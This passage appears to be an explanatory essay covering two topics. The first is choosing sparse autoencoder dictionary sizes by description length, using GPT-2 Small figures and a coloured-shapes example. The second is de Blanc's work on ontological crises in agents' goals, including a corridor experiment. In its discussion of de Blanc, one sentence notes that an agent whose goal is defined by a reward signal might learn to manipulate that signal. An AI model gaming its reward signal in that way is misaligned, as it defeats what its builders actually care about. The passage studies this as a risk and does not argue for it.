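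The raw activation vector is one extreme. In GPT-2 Small it has 768 numbers, which take 5,376 bits per token at seven bits each. The other extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text, so only one entry is active at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and texts of 128 tokens, naming the entry would take about 2,000 bits, and the dictionary would be impossibly long. One sparse autoencoder (SAE) needed 1,405 bits per token. An SAE doesn't rebuild the activations exactly, so the comparison is fair only if the allowed error is also fixed.

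In the coloured-shapes example, which dictionary gives the shorter total description can depend on the number of pictures and how the latents are encoded. Naming two of six latents separately takes 2 × log₂ 6 = 5.17 bits per picture, and naming one of nine takes log₂ 9 = 3.17, so the nine-latent dictionary saves two bits per picture. But it has three more directions, and if each takes 5,376 bits to store, they add 16,128 bits. The nine-latent dictionary then gives a shorter total description only after 8,064 pictures. If the code for the six-latent dictionary instead names one of three colours and one of three shapes, it also needs only 3.17 bits per picture, and that dictionary gives the shorter total description for any number of pictures.

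Newer work changes both how units are penalized and what counts as a unit. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for using a direction at all, which its analysis treats as a penalty for introducing a new basic element. This penalty has a similar effect to AXIOM's threshold for new components. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) groups directions into blocks and finds the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. A unit in a network therefore need not be a single direction, and a researcher who counts directions may be counting parts of units.

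Description length gives a principled way to choose a dictionary size, but the choice depends on the data, the code and the tolerance for error, so neither a smaller nor a larger dictionary is better in general. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. This is sensible as long as nobody treats that dictionary's latents as a list of everything in the network.

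### When a goal refers to objects that are gone

Changing how a model divides the world can do more damage in a system that acts. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. For example, its goal might be to keep a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the motion of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it can predict better but can no longer work out which outcomes to prefer. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean the agent's model of its environment.

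An agent's goal can still apply after its model changes if the goal is defined by what the agent senses, such as a reward signal, because its sensors stay the same. De Blanc rejects this approach because the people who build an agent usually care about the world, and the agent might learn to manipulate the signal. He tries instead to translate the goal from the old model to the new one.

De Blanc's method covers models with a finite number of states. Let U be a function that assigns a value to each state of the old model. He looks for a mapping φ that turns each state of the new model into a set of probabilities over states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average of U over the old states, weighted by these probabilities. He also looks for a mapping ψ in the other direction (he writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be an exact inverse).

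De Blanc tests a pair of mappings by translating a state of the new model into the old model with φ, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back with ψ. This should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when starting from the old model, and the two models should also make the same predictions about what the agent will sense. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and has a program search for the mappings with the smallest total.

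He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It can move left or right and sense whether it is at either end. At first it believes the corridor has four cells, and then it discovers there are five. The best mappings from ten runs matched the cells as follows.

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
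| 3 | 2 or 3, each with a probability of about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right-hand end therefore keeps a value of 1 and every other cell has a value of 0, as it should. But this goal was easy to translate because the agent can sense the end of the corridor in both models. If the goal had been to stand in the old cell 2, the new cell 2 would have a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, although no one had decided that the middle cell was half as good.

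De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is roughly true for most cells, but not for the new middle cell, which the old model left out and for which the mapping works worst. After a round trip, that cell comes back as itself with probability 0.28 and as one of its two neighbours with probability 0.72.

He presents the method as a first attempt. It applies only to models with finitely many states, requires the sensors and actions to stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. The search also got stuck in different places on different runs. The mapping compares states of the whole world, so it doesn't identify which object in the new model, if any, is the one the goal was about.

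Giving the agent fewer objects would not prevent a crisis, because one can occur whenever the agent replaces its model with a better one. Keeping the old objects as a second, coarser description alongside the new one can help. A physicist with a quantum model can still work out a room's temperature, so a goal about temperature can survive the loss of clearly defined atoms. Goals about a particular individual are harder to save. If someone tells a robot to protect an amoeba, and the robot's model doesn't allow for division, then once the amoeba divides the robot can't work out what to protect, even with a perfect record of the two daughters. Whoever set the goal has to say whether it now covers one daughter, both or neither.
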